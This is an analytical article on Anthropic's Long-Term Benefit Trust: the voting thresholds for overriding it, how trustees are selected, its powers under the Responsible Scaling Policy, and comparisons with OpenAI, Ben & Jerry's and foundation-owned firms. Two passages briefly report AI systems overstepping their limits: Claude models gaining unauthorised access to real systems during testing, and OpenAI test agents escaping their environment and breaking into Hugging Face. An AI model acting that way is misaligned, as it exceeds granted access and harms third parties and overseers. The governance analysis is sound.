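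Rijo reports that holders also lose the stock if they go to work for a rival. Anthropic wouldn't want a competitor's staff voting on its governance. But a safety researcher who resigned over a release would have the most to say about that governance, and would lose their vote by joining another AI company.

The trustees may have had little chance to object to the founders' new Class F share. The 2024 charter gave them five calendar days to intervene before Anthropic sold or transferred stock with 50% or more of the total voting power. At 50.1%, the Class F share would only just have met that threshold, if the clause was still in force and covered newly issued stock. Stein-Perlman thought he would have preferred a threshold of 2%, though he was unsure what downsides that would have for the company.

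### Counting the votes after the listing

If the old 85% rule applied to all general votes after the listing, Class F would give the founders 50.1% of the total vote, and they would need another 34.9 percentage points. Class A shares carry the remaining 49.9%, so the founders would need about 70% of the Class A vote. Holders of just over 30% of Class A could block them.

The founders also own Class A shares. Press reports differ on how much of Anthropic they own, but the prospectus's ownership table, as reproduced by Financial Express, lists each founder with about 3.2% of Class A after the offering. Together, the seven hold about 1.68 billion shares, or roughly 22% of the class. Their share of the whole company is smaller because Class N stock also has a claim on profits. About 1% of each founder's total is options and stock units, which don't normally carry votes until they become shares.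 The final percentages may also differ slightly because the underwriters used their option to buy 147 million additional shares from Anthropic.

The founders' own shares together carry about 11.2% of all votes. If every founder supported an override, they would start with 61.3% of the votes. Other Class A holders would have the remaining 38.7%.

| Threshold, as a share of all general votes | Points the founders would still need | Share of other holders' Class A votes |
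|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 5.4 | 14% |
| 75% | 13.7 | 35% |
| 85% | 23.7 | 61% |

These figures assume that everyone else votes. The 2024 charter measured its thresholds against all outstanding voting power, so not voting had the same effect as voting no. If a quarter of the other Class A votes were not cast under an 85% rule, the founders would need about 82% of the remaining three quarters. Low turnout would therefore help the trust, although it strengthens the founders in ordinary elections.

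The founders' 11.2 points will probably shrink, because they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they gave up the votes along with the shares, they would need more than two-thirds of the other Class A votes to reach 85%. But they might keep the votes. Dario Amodei already has irrevocable proxies to vote about 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend grants. Those shares are a tiny fraction of Class A, but similar proxies could cover much larger gifts.

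Suppose Anthropic added employees' Class E votes to the same pool and kept the 85% threshold. The founders and employees could then win without any other Class A votes only if Class E carried about 158 votes for every 100 general votes. With a two-thirds threshold, they would need about 16 Class E votes per 100. These figures leave out Class A shares that employees own.

If Zvi is right that the founders and employees can override the trust together, the rule is probably not a simple 85% of all votes pooled together. Anthropic may instead have set a lower threshold or required each class to approve separately. If each class approved by simple majority, four founders would control the Class F vote, and the override would then need just over half of the Class E votes. No Class A holder could block it, however large their stake.

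Ordinary investors would have a say under an 85% pool, where a few large funds could save the trust or help to end it, but they would have none under separate votes by founders and employees. Anyone who relies on the trust should check the filed charter and trust agreement to see what percentage is required, whether the classes vote together, and whether an unused vote counts as a no.

The lawyers defended the original override as a protection for stockholders. An override held by the founders and employees would mainly protect the founders when they disagree with the trustees. It could also increase the founders' power over the board. If the override ended the Class T share and the trust's four seats passed to the general vote, four founders could elect all seven directors.

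In the earlier example of four trustees who oppose a release, the trustees could win the board vote and still lose the dispute if the founders persuaded enough employees that the trustees were wrong. That would be difficult, because an open vote to remove a safety body would embarrass a company that had advertised it. But trustees who fear such a vote may also avoid the disputes they were appointed to take on.

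### After the founders leave

The founders' Class F share would begin to expire only after five of the original seven members had left without successors. Until then, the remaining members keep the full 50.1%. If three members remained, two of them would be a majority and could direct all of it.

According to Zvi, Class E expires when Class F does, so neither group could then take part in the override he describes. He expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. The trustees would still elect a majority of the board, and Class A holders would choose the other directors without the founders outvoting them.

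The board would then become staggered, with directors divided into three groups of similar size, serving three-year terms, and one group up for election each year, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. Many companies once used this arrangement to resist hostile takeovers, because a buyer could not replace the whole board at a single meeting.

A board of seven might be split into groups of two, two and three. As long as the trust elects four directors, a hostile buyer cannot win a majority through the general seats, so staggering the elections adds little protection. Staggering becomes important if Class T is also gone and stockholders elect all seven directors, because a buyer would then need two annual elections to gain a majority.

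Staggered terms could also weaken the trustees. Under Delaware law, stockholders can remove a director from a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the charter says otherwise. Repeatedly voting for hasty releases probably doesn't count as cause. For the trustees to be able to threaten removal after Class F expires, the charter has to preserve their right to remove directors without cause.

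Anthropic has also planned for the end of Class T, or its transfer to someone with no commitment to the mission. It told investors it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If either happened, directors would still have to follow the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose", according to The Standard.

Those provisions would leave Anthropic with only the lenient balancing duty of any PBC, and investors who wanted only profit could elect its directors. The charter's purpose clause might not last either, because a Delaware company can normally amend its charter if its board and a majority of the outstanding vote approve. A founder who copies this structure should require a higher vote to change that clause too, and make sure the requirement still applies after the trust ends.

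## How trustees are chosen, what they are told and what they have done

A trust's usefulness depends on its trustees, even if nobody can end the trust. Anthropic's trustees elect four of the company's seven directors, so anyone who influences the choice of trustees also has some influence over the board.

### Selection, terms and pay

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023, after what Anthropic described as a year-long search and interview process. Since then, the serving trustees have elected each new trustee. Morley and colleagues compare this to the way a hospital or similar nonprofit is run, with directors choosing their own successors.

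Before appointing a new trustee, the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but neither the directors nor the chief executive can veto a candidate. Consulting them is useful because the company may know of a conflict of interest that the trustees have missed, and its staff will be more open with a trustee they respect. But it makes the supervision partly circular, because the trustees can remove four of the directors, and those directors comment on who the trustees will be. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, also comments, although the directors oversee him. A candidate he strongly disliked would probably not be appointed, since the trustees depend on his staff for much of what they learn.

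Trustees serve one-year terms, which the lawyers say ensures that their peers re-evaluate them often. Neil Buddy Shah has served since 2023, so his colleagues have presumably renewed his term about three times. Short terms make it easy to replace a trustee who never reads the papers, but also one who asks awkward questions, because the others can decline to renew the term. Nobody outside the trust votes on renewals, so trustees are accountable only to each other.

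The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, take no share of its profits and are paid only for their time and service, as Anthropic stated when Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026. This removes the most obvious reason to favour a higher share price over caution, but other financial reasons remain.

A trustee who would like a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with management. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, became an Anthropic trustee in January 2026. He stepped down in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of its policy work and its relations with governments. There is no public evidence that he was lenient with the company as a trustee, and his earlier career suits the new post. A founder who copies the trust could require a gap of about two years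 between serving as a trustee and working for the company, though this might put off some good candidates.

A trustee could also have an indirect interest in the share price if their employer hoped for a grant from Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into the fund, which will donate to philanthropic organisations (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Shah runs a large health charity, the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The concern is hypothetical, but a ban on personal stakes should still come with a rule about grants to trustees' employers.

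### Membership since 2023

Shah is the only one of the first five trustees who still serves.

| Date | Joined | Left | Trustees afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah, Paul Christiano, Zach Robinson | | 5 |
| By May 2024 | | Matheny, Christiano | 3 |
| 2025 | Richard Fontaine | | 4 |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Bahl, Robinson | 3 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke | | 4 |
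| August 2026 | | Cuéllar | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs | | 4 |

The trust seems to have had at least one empty seat since its first trustee left. In July 2026 Anthropic still planned to add a fifth trustee, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*, but a month later it hired one of the four existing trustees.

Empty seats give each remaining trustee more power. Only three trustees were serving in April 2026, when Narasimhan's election gave the trust its announced majority on the board. If the trustees vote by simple majority, two people could have decided who held most of the board seats at a company investors valued at $965 billion the next month. With four trustees, a vote can end in a tie.

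The trustees' backgrounds have changed too. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which works on keeping AI systems in line with what people intend, and Matheny runs the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. The other three came from charities. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* calls Matheny and Christiano the trust's two AI safety experts. Matheny left over a potential or apparent conflict of interest. When both had left and neither had been replaced, the post warned that it would be "quite concerning" if their replacements came from other fields and the trust also chose directors from outside AI safety.

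That is largely what happened. Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Cuéllar brought experience in law and diplomacy, and Bernanke in economics. Anthropic's July 2026 summary of the trustees' experience listed global health, national security, law, policy and economics, but not AI safety. Yet according to NDTV Profit's account of the prospectus three months later, the trustees are also meant to have expertise in AI safety, which fits the trust of 2023 better than the present one.

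The change is defensible. When Anthropic (2026) announced Cuéllar's appointment, Shah argued that AI was reshaping economies, security and the balance of power between nations, and that the trust needed people who understood these changes. Cuéllar had also helped lead California's working group on frontier AI models. If the main harms turn out to be mass unemployment or an arms race, an economist and a security expert may see them coming sooner than a specialist in training methods would.

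Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, partly fills the technical gap. He was on the team that found that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. He has also written about how to keep AI-assisted research reproducible when a model can give different answers to the same question. With that background, he should be able to tell when an experiment doesn't support its conclusion, but he is less likely to know how a language model can pass a safety test and still be dangerous.

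Anthropic said that Bernanke, a trustee, would also contribute to its economic research. This probably improves the research, but a trustee who has helped with a project is poorly placed to judge it later.

### What the trustees may ask to see

An agreement with Anthropic gives the trustees what Morley and his co-authors call a broad power to request information and resources, as long as each request is reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse for certain reasons. The lawyers' two examples are protecting customers' confidential information and avoiding expense or effort that is clearly unreasonable and "manifestly exceeds the benefit" to the trust.

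The second example sets a high bar for refusing. Anthropic could hardly object to the expense if a trustee asked for the raw results of a weapons test that were already on a company server, though it could if asked to repeat six months of testing with a different method. The first example is more of a problem, because some of the most useful evidence about a model comes from how customers use it. A trustee who wanted to know how a government agency was using Claude might get only an anonymised summary. The lawyers introduce both examples with "such", so there may be other grounds for refusal, and anyone assessing the trust should look for them in the agreement itself.

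Trustees also need to know what to ask for before they can use a right to request information. They have other careers, and few of them could guess that a particular test exists, let alone that somebody ran it badly. Anthropic's review of its first year under its safety policy, published in October 2024, reported several problems of this kind. The company had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the tests did not establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that these problems posed minimal risk, and it may have been right. But a trustee who relied on staff summaries could have missed all of them unless the staff had noticed them first.

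Trustees could use their right to resources to ask for their own budget and staff, so it may matter more than their right to information. One full-time technical adviser who answered to the trust and talked regularly to Anthropic's researchers would probably help the trust more than another eminent trustee would. An adviser employed by Anthropic would be the second-best option.

### The trust's part in the Responsible Scaling Policy

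The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's own set of rules for the risk assessments and safeguards that more capable models require. The first version, from September 2023, required the board to consult the trust before approving changes to the policy.

It also contained a promise to pause training more powerful models if their development outran Anthropic's safety procedures. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a forum post, quotes the company as saying that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that case. The promise was still there in May 2025, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, which committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

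Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Under the old rule, Anthropic had to make its own models safe enough whatever its competitors did. In the introduction to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it argues that if one developer stops alone, the world could become less safe, because the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to unilaterally. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

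The change introduced two kinds of document. Anthropic sets public goals for its safety work in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress, but the goals are not hard commitments. It assesses the dangers of its models in a Risk Report and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify those dangers.

In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of its policy that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, as any company is. Under the old policy, a trustee who wanted a pause could ask whether the company was keeping a written promise, but now the trustee has to persuade people that a pause is wise.

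At about the same time, and perhaps in exchange, the trust gained several powers over safety decisions. The first came with version 3.0 and concerns marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what other companies' models already pose. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic needs approval from both its board and the trust to go ahead if the decision rests partly on an assessment of marginal risk.

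Suppose Anthropic has a model that would help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, and a rival has already released one that is nearly as helpful. The overall risk is high, but Anthropic might argue that its own model adds little to it. A company under commercial pressure will find this argument very attractive, so it makes sense to require outside consent before the company relies on it. If the trustees' consent were required, the four trustees in the earlier example who oppose a release would have something close to a veto when Anthropic made this argument, without having to replace directors.

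Anthropic writes the assessment, which is the weak point. If the company concludes that the overall risk is low, the decision no longer rests on marginal risk and the trustees' approval isn't needed. A trustee who suspects that the overall risk is higher than reported has to rely on advice and on the board.

Version 3.2, effective April 29, partly fixed this. According to Anthropic's log of changes, the trust may now request an external review of a Risk Report, and the company's choice of reviewer needs the trust's approval. The company must also brief the trustees regularly. The power to approve reviewers is probably the most valuable of these changes, because a company that chooses its own reviewer can choose a lenient one. Anthropic writes in the log that the new version "formalizes" the briefing requirement, which suggests that briefings already took place. If so, the trust had relied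 on the company's goodwill for them for more than two years.

Trustees need technical judgment to use these powers. Anthropic plans to have at least one disinterested outside expert review its reports once its models are "highly capable", which means either that they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that AI has roughly doubled the rate of AI progress. If better algorithms and more computing power together normally improve AI ninefold in a year, the second test requires an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), because a doubled rate means two years' progress in one. A trustee who thought it required only an eighteenfold improvement would expect it to be met far too early.

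Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached an earlier version of this threshold, and that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". An independent opinion is most useful when the evidence is unclear, but the trustees will need help to form one.

All of these powers come from a policy that Anthropic describes as voluntary and as a living document. The company issued five versions of it between late February and early July 2026. Weakening the trust's Class T share would take a difficult amendment, but Anthropic could remove the trustees' say over reviewers by publishing a new version of the policy. An investor or regulator who gives the company credit for these powers should ask whether the trustees can block their removal.

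### What the trustees have done

The clearest part of the trust's record is the directors it has elected. When Bahl and Robinson left, Shah credited them with helping to appoint Kreps and Hastings. But an election can be an independent decision or a formality, depending on who found the candidates and whether the trustees rejected any.

The Financial Times has reported that trustees encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of its Mythos model. If the report is right, the trustees did what Anthropic says they are for, advising on a serious risk before a product reaches the public. This is some evidence that they are active, but weaker evidence that they made a difference, because Anthropic may already have planned to limit the release. To judge their influence, one would have to know what the company planned before they spoke.

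No trustee seems to have commented publicly on the dropped pledge to pause, or on the testing incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company said it planned to work with METR, an outside evaluator, on an independent review of those incidents. The trustees' best-known public remarks come from Anthropic's announcements of arrivals and departures. Bahl was "impressed by the seriousness" of the leadership's approach to safety, and Robinson was glad that the company remained in the hands of people who care about its mission. People rarely criticise an organisation in a farewell notice, so their praise is weak evidence that all is well.

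Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. In 2023 it said the trust could, for example, ensure that the company's leaders have incentives to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks and to make security strong enough to resist a nation state. Zvi sees the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. A governance body finds capable directors, watches for conflicts of interest and plans for the chief executive's succession, while a safety body would also form its own view of whether a particular model is too dangerous to release.

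The company has a better case on the trustees' powers, because since April 2026 they have had real tools for questioning a Risk Report. But Zvi is right about the trustees' backgrounds, as none of the four now serving made their name in AI safety. They could make up for this by hiring experts or insisting on demanding reviewers. Until there is some sign that they do, Zvi's description seems more accurate.

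One commenter on the forum post about the 2023 policy disputed a statement, seemingly from Anthropic's general counsel, about conflicts with stockholders' interests. The commenter thought that a PBC's board could dismiss the chief executive for the public's benefit and win in court, even if it openly expected the decision to cost stockholders a great deal. But the commenter also took the statement as evidence that the trust would not provide a meaningful check in practice. The *Drakes Landing* ruling makes the commenter's legal argument look stronger. The practical worry is still fair, since directors tend to follow their lawyers' advice and may be more timid than the law requires.

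### Why silence proves little, and what would prove more

A long public silence from trustees has at least three possible explanations. They may agree with the executives. They may disagree but win their arguments in private, where executives are likely to be more candid with them than if they had criticised the company in the press. Or they may be too busy, too poorly informed or too deferential to object.

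Public silence is only weak evidence that a trust is idle, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that the trust is as likely to be active as idle. Suppose also that an active trust, which works mainly through private advice, would leave no public trace in nine years out of ten, and that an idle one would never leave any. After three silent years, the chance that the trust is active falls only from 50% to about 42%. A press report like the one about Mythos raises that chance again, by an amount that depends on who told the newspaper and why.

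In 2023 Anthropic said it was not yet ready to offer the trust as an example to others, and wrote that "we are empiricists and want to see how it works". It did not say what result would count as failure. Outsiders would need records that show whether the trustees are doing anything.

| Record | What an active trust would probably leave | What an idle trust would probably leave |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | Specific questions, follow-ups and a few refusals | Little beyond the regular briefings |
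| Drafts of Risk Reports | Trustees' comments, and changes made before publication | Drafts that arrive too late to change |
| Choice of outside reviewers | Some names rejected or replaced | Approval of every name the company put forward |
| Approvals based on marginal risk | Conditions, delays or split votes | Quick and unanimous consent |
| Searches for directors | Candidates whom the trustees found themselves | A shortlist from management |

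The dates in these records would often be more useful than the contents for judging the trustees' influence. If the trustees received a Risk Report a month before a release and the company changed its plans a week after they commented, that would be strong evidence that they influenced the decision. They could have had little influence if they received the report on the morning of the release.

Counting approvals alone could mislead, because executives may never propose something they know the trustees will object to. A very effective trust could therefore have approved everything put to it. Early drafts would show whether the company had softened a plan before it reached the trustees, and perhaps whether anyone mentioned the trustees as the reason.

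Most of this material is too sensitive to publish in full, and trustees would write less if they expected their words to be made public. But each year Anthropic could publish the number of meetings, information requests, refusals, external reviews requested and reviewers turned down, along with the grounds for each refusal, without exposing a customer or a trade secret. A regulator could ask for the underlying papers in confidence. Someone invited to become a trustee is in an even better position, and should ask to see the log of past requests before accepting.

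## Other ways to bind a company to a mission

All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, where a nonprofit controlled the company, but they chose a different structure for Anthropic. A founder today could still copy OpenAI's structure. Other options are an independent board inside a larger group, as at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, and control by a foundation, as at the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. The people guarding the mission at OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's have fought the investors in public, which Anthropic's trustees have never had to do.

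### How OpenAI's board lost to its staff and investors

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. In 2019 it moved its staff and business into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. Fried and Reiter (2026) describe the terms in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*. Investors' profits were capped at a fixed multiple of their investment, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and chose their own successors. OpenAI told investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft came to own 49% of the subsidiary and committed up to $13 billion, but it could not elect or remove any directors.

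In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Sam Altman (the chief executive), Greg Brockman (the chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo were outsiders. On November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no details. Press reports at the time cited worries that he was selling products too fast to be safe, a quarrel over a research paper in which Toner had criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, and personal friction.

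The board had every legal right to do this, and Microsoft heard about it only minutes beforehand. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital began to campaign for Altman's return. On November 19 the directors refused to give way and named a new interim chief executive, and Microsoft responded by offering jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it, and so did Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive three days earlier. On November 22 the board agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had acted against him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. (Time's count of three directors leaves out Sutskever, who had changed sides.)

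The investors won without a vote because most of OpenAI's value lay in employees who were free to leave. Many of them owned equity in a company worth more than $80 billion, as Time reported, and stood to lose it if the company collapsed. They could also go to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs.

It also undermined the board's appeal to its mission. When an executive protested that the directors could not have a duty to let the company die, one director answered that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". That might be true if destroying OpenAI stopped the work, but if the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have built much the same systems with no nonprofit overseeing them.

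The directors also weakened their position by giving their largest investor almost no notice and asking employees to accept a serious charge without evidence. They might have kept more of the staff on their side if they had published a specific account of what Altman had concealed.

### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the for-profit business. The business would become a PBC without a profit cap, and the nonprofit would keep a large stake. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, had to review the change. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025.

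The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*. Microsoft held about 27%, and other investors and staff held the remaining 47%. The foundation will get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

The Foundation controls OpenAI through a special share class, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI's *Our structure* adds that the Foundation can replace them at any time. (Anthropic also has Class N stock, but it carries no vote.) Other stockholders have a weak power of removal. Holders of two-thirds of the remaining shares can remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months, but the Foundation fills the empty seats. If each of those shares carries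 one vote, Microsoft has about 36% of them (27 ÷ 74) and can block any such removal by itself.

The most unusual term in OpenAI's charter suspends a PBC's usual balancing duty on safety and security issues. Directors must then consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and may not consider stockholders' financial interests at all. Anthropic's directors are permitted, but not required, to put their company's mission first.

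The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend all the company's board meetings and receives everything its directors receive.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists these commitments as conditions for not objecting to the deal. It also explains the attorney general's standing. Under Delaware law she represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. The signed agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) contains further terms:

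- The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a significant cut in its own Class N rights.
- The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
- Senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.
- The company must give the Foundation the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.
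- A San Francisco court will hear any disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

The notice rule gives California time to act but no automatic veto. Even so, these terms are much stronger than anything a member of the public can invoke against Anthropic's trust. The 2024 plan failed even though OpenAI's managers and investors both wanted to end the nonprofit's control, which is good evidence that a charity's obligations are hard to shed.

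### Whether the Foundation uses its powers

After OpenAI's restructuring, the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the company, except for Kolter. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. A critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the company.

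Kolter has since testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that his committee twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that at other times its requests for more data held up a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony and finds it encouraging. Kolter said the company did not push back, but he has an interest in saying so, and he did not say which models were involved or how long the delays lasted. Still, there is nothing comparable on the public record about Anthropic's trustees.

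The same campaign found more reason for concern in an incident of July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On June 27, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about these earlier warning signs. It could have intervened, because its authority covers model development as well as release. But its best-known power, to halt a release, doesn't prevent harm from a model the company is still testing.

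Part-time directors will rarely catch such a problem without help. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to oversee the company, although it had hired people to run its grants. The Foundation could easily fill this gap, because California's terms entitle it to ask for oversight staff and give its own board the final decision.

The overlap between the boards has shrunk slightly. The attorneys general of Delaware and California both required the OpenAI Foundation to have, within a year of the restructuring, a second director who sits only on its board. The Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's first five trustees, to its board and its safety committee. He can attend the company's board meetings but can't vote there. This appears to meet Delaware's condition. California's version refers to a "current" director, which could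 mean someone already on the board in October 2025, though it is hard to see what such a strict reading would achieve. The appointment gives the Foundation a specialist in AI alignment, while Anthropic has none among its present trustees.

OpenAI has reportedly planned to go public in 2027 or sooner. Anyone considering buying its shares should check whether the Foundation's Class N rights and the committee's approval right, which rests on a separate contract, will both survive the listing. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor and co-author of the paper on Ben & Jerry's risk, told Fortune that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen the terms if those terms depressed the share price (Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

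### An independent board inside a larger company

When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to keep a separate board for its new subsidiary. Nine of the eleven seats went to independent directors who elected their own successors, and Unilever filled the other two. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the "essential integrity" of the brand, and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

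This worked for about twenty years, with some friction. According to the board, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after the directors objected that the closure would violate the social mission.

In July 2021 the board of Ben & Jerry's decided to stop sales in the Israeli-occupied territories. The company announced that it would not renew the contract of its Israeli licensee, who could not legally refuse to sell there while selling in Israel. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise to the announcement that the brand would stay in Israel in some other way. Several American states sold their pension funds' Unilever securities, and the licensee sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories. The directors then sued Unilever, settled, and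 sued again in 2024 over how Unilever was carrying out that settlement.

At the end of 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum amended the subsidiary's bylaws to impose a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which removed the board's chair and two other directors. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct. The remaining independent directors resigned instead, leaving only the owner's two appointees. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge the changes.

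The directors had real but narrow powers. They could say what the brand stood for, but the owner paid the bills, could sell parts of the business, and chose the executive who wrote the announcements. According to the directors, Unilever stopped paying them during the first lawsuit. A founder who negotiates for such a board when selling a company should secure the board's budget in advance and, above all, prevent the owner from changing the bylaws alone.

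The arrangement still has merit for a founder who is selling the company anyway. The founder can keep some influence over a few named subjects, and the buyer can accept this because it controls the rest of the business. A board with authority over safety testing alone might work inside a large technology group. Its authority would need a clear definition, since Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever disagreed over whether a boycott was part of the social mission.

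### Companies controlled by foundations

The Novo Nordisk Foundation chooses most of the shareholder-elected directors of Novo Nordisk, a company with public investors in Denmark and the United States. Its statutes give it four objectives: to provide a stable basis for the company's business and research, to support medical research, to support hospital research on diabetes in Denmark, and to support scientific, humanitarian and social causes. The last three need a steady flow of money from the company, so the Foundation wants much the same thing as other shareholders, although it may be more patient.

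Research on performance is consistent with this. The legal scholars Eldar and Ørberg, whom Fried and Reiter quote, concluded that the Foundation controls Novo Nordisk "primarily for profit" and that the company maximises its cash flows much as its competitors do. Foundation control can also have costs. A 2008 study by Klick and Sitkoff found such costs at the American chocolate maker Hershey, where a trust that supports a school holds about 80% of the votes. The trustees are supposed to maximise income for the school but can have their own preferences.

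These findings don't show that foundation control helps companies survive. Old, successful examples such as Carlsberg are easy to name, partly because the failures have disappeared. A fair test would follow every company that a foundation once controlled, including those that went bankrupt or were sold.

Foundation ownership protects a company from takeovers and impatient investors, which is valuable if the founder mainly fears a sale. It does much less to prevent harmful products. A foundation that depends on dividends to fund science has no special reason to delay a profitable AI model, and may have a reason not to. The purpose a founder gives the foundation therefore matters more than foundation ownership itself.

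Some companies avoid the conflict by having no outside investors who want a higher share price. A purpose trust, the same legal form as Anthropic's trust, holds all the voting shares of the clothing company Patagonia, and a nonprofit owns the rest. At the German engineering group Bosch, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the equity but has no control rights, while a separate industrial trust has 93% of the votes. Frontier AI developers could hardly do the same, because they need far more money than their profits or donors can supply.

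### The argument that guardians can do too much

Critics of mission-driven boards usually expect them to do too little. Nobody rewards the directors for protecting the public, while founders, investors and staff with shares press them to put profit first. Fried and Reiter accept this but argue that such boards can also do too much. They call people "guardians" if they choose their own successors and may override investors for the sake of a mission. Investors cannot remove a fully insulated guardian, and a goal as broad as benefiting humanity has no clear measure of success. A guardian may therefore harm both investors and the mission, a danger Fried and Reiter call "Ben & Jerry's risk".

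They count only three companies whose guardians had a mission that conflicted sharply with investors' interests: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors tried to end sales in Israel, and the licensee ended up with permanent rights. At OpenAI, the directors removed a chief executive they distrusted. He returned, most of them lost their seats, and leading safety-minded researchers eventually left. Hershey and Novo Nordisk don't count, because their controlling bodies want profits too.

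Guardians can backfire, as the paper argues, but its two failures are less clear than it suggests. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the boycott announcement, but it also published disappointing results then. Its chief executive announced his retirement fourteen months later, but the Reuters headline that the paper cites for the retirement mentions a "GSK debacle" and an activist investor, not ice cream. The directors also won a settlement in which Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups, and later $2 million a year for at least ten years for Palestinian almond farmers, though the directors afterwards accused it of breaking these promises. Fried discloses that he has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

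Fried and Reiter mainly recommend giving investors a way to remove guardians. They call Anthropic's supermajority override a "kill switch" and are confident that it makes a collapse like OpenAI's much less likely, because trustees who know that stockholders can end the trust will try not to provoke them. They admit that the switch also weakens the trustees and makes them more likely to do too little. But they doubt that stockholders would use it if humanity were really in danger, partly because investors would fear public criticism or government action.

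That assumption is too optimistic, because in a real dispute the two sides would disagree about whether the danger existed. Investors who thought the trustees had misread a safety test could end the trust in good conscience, and the public might learn only later who was right.

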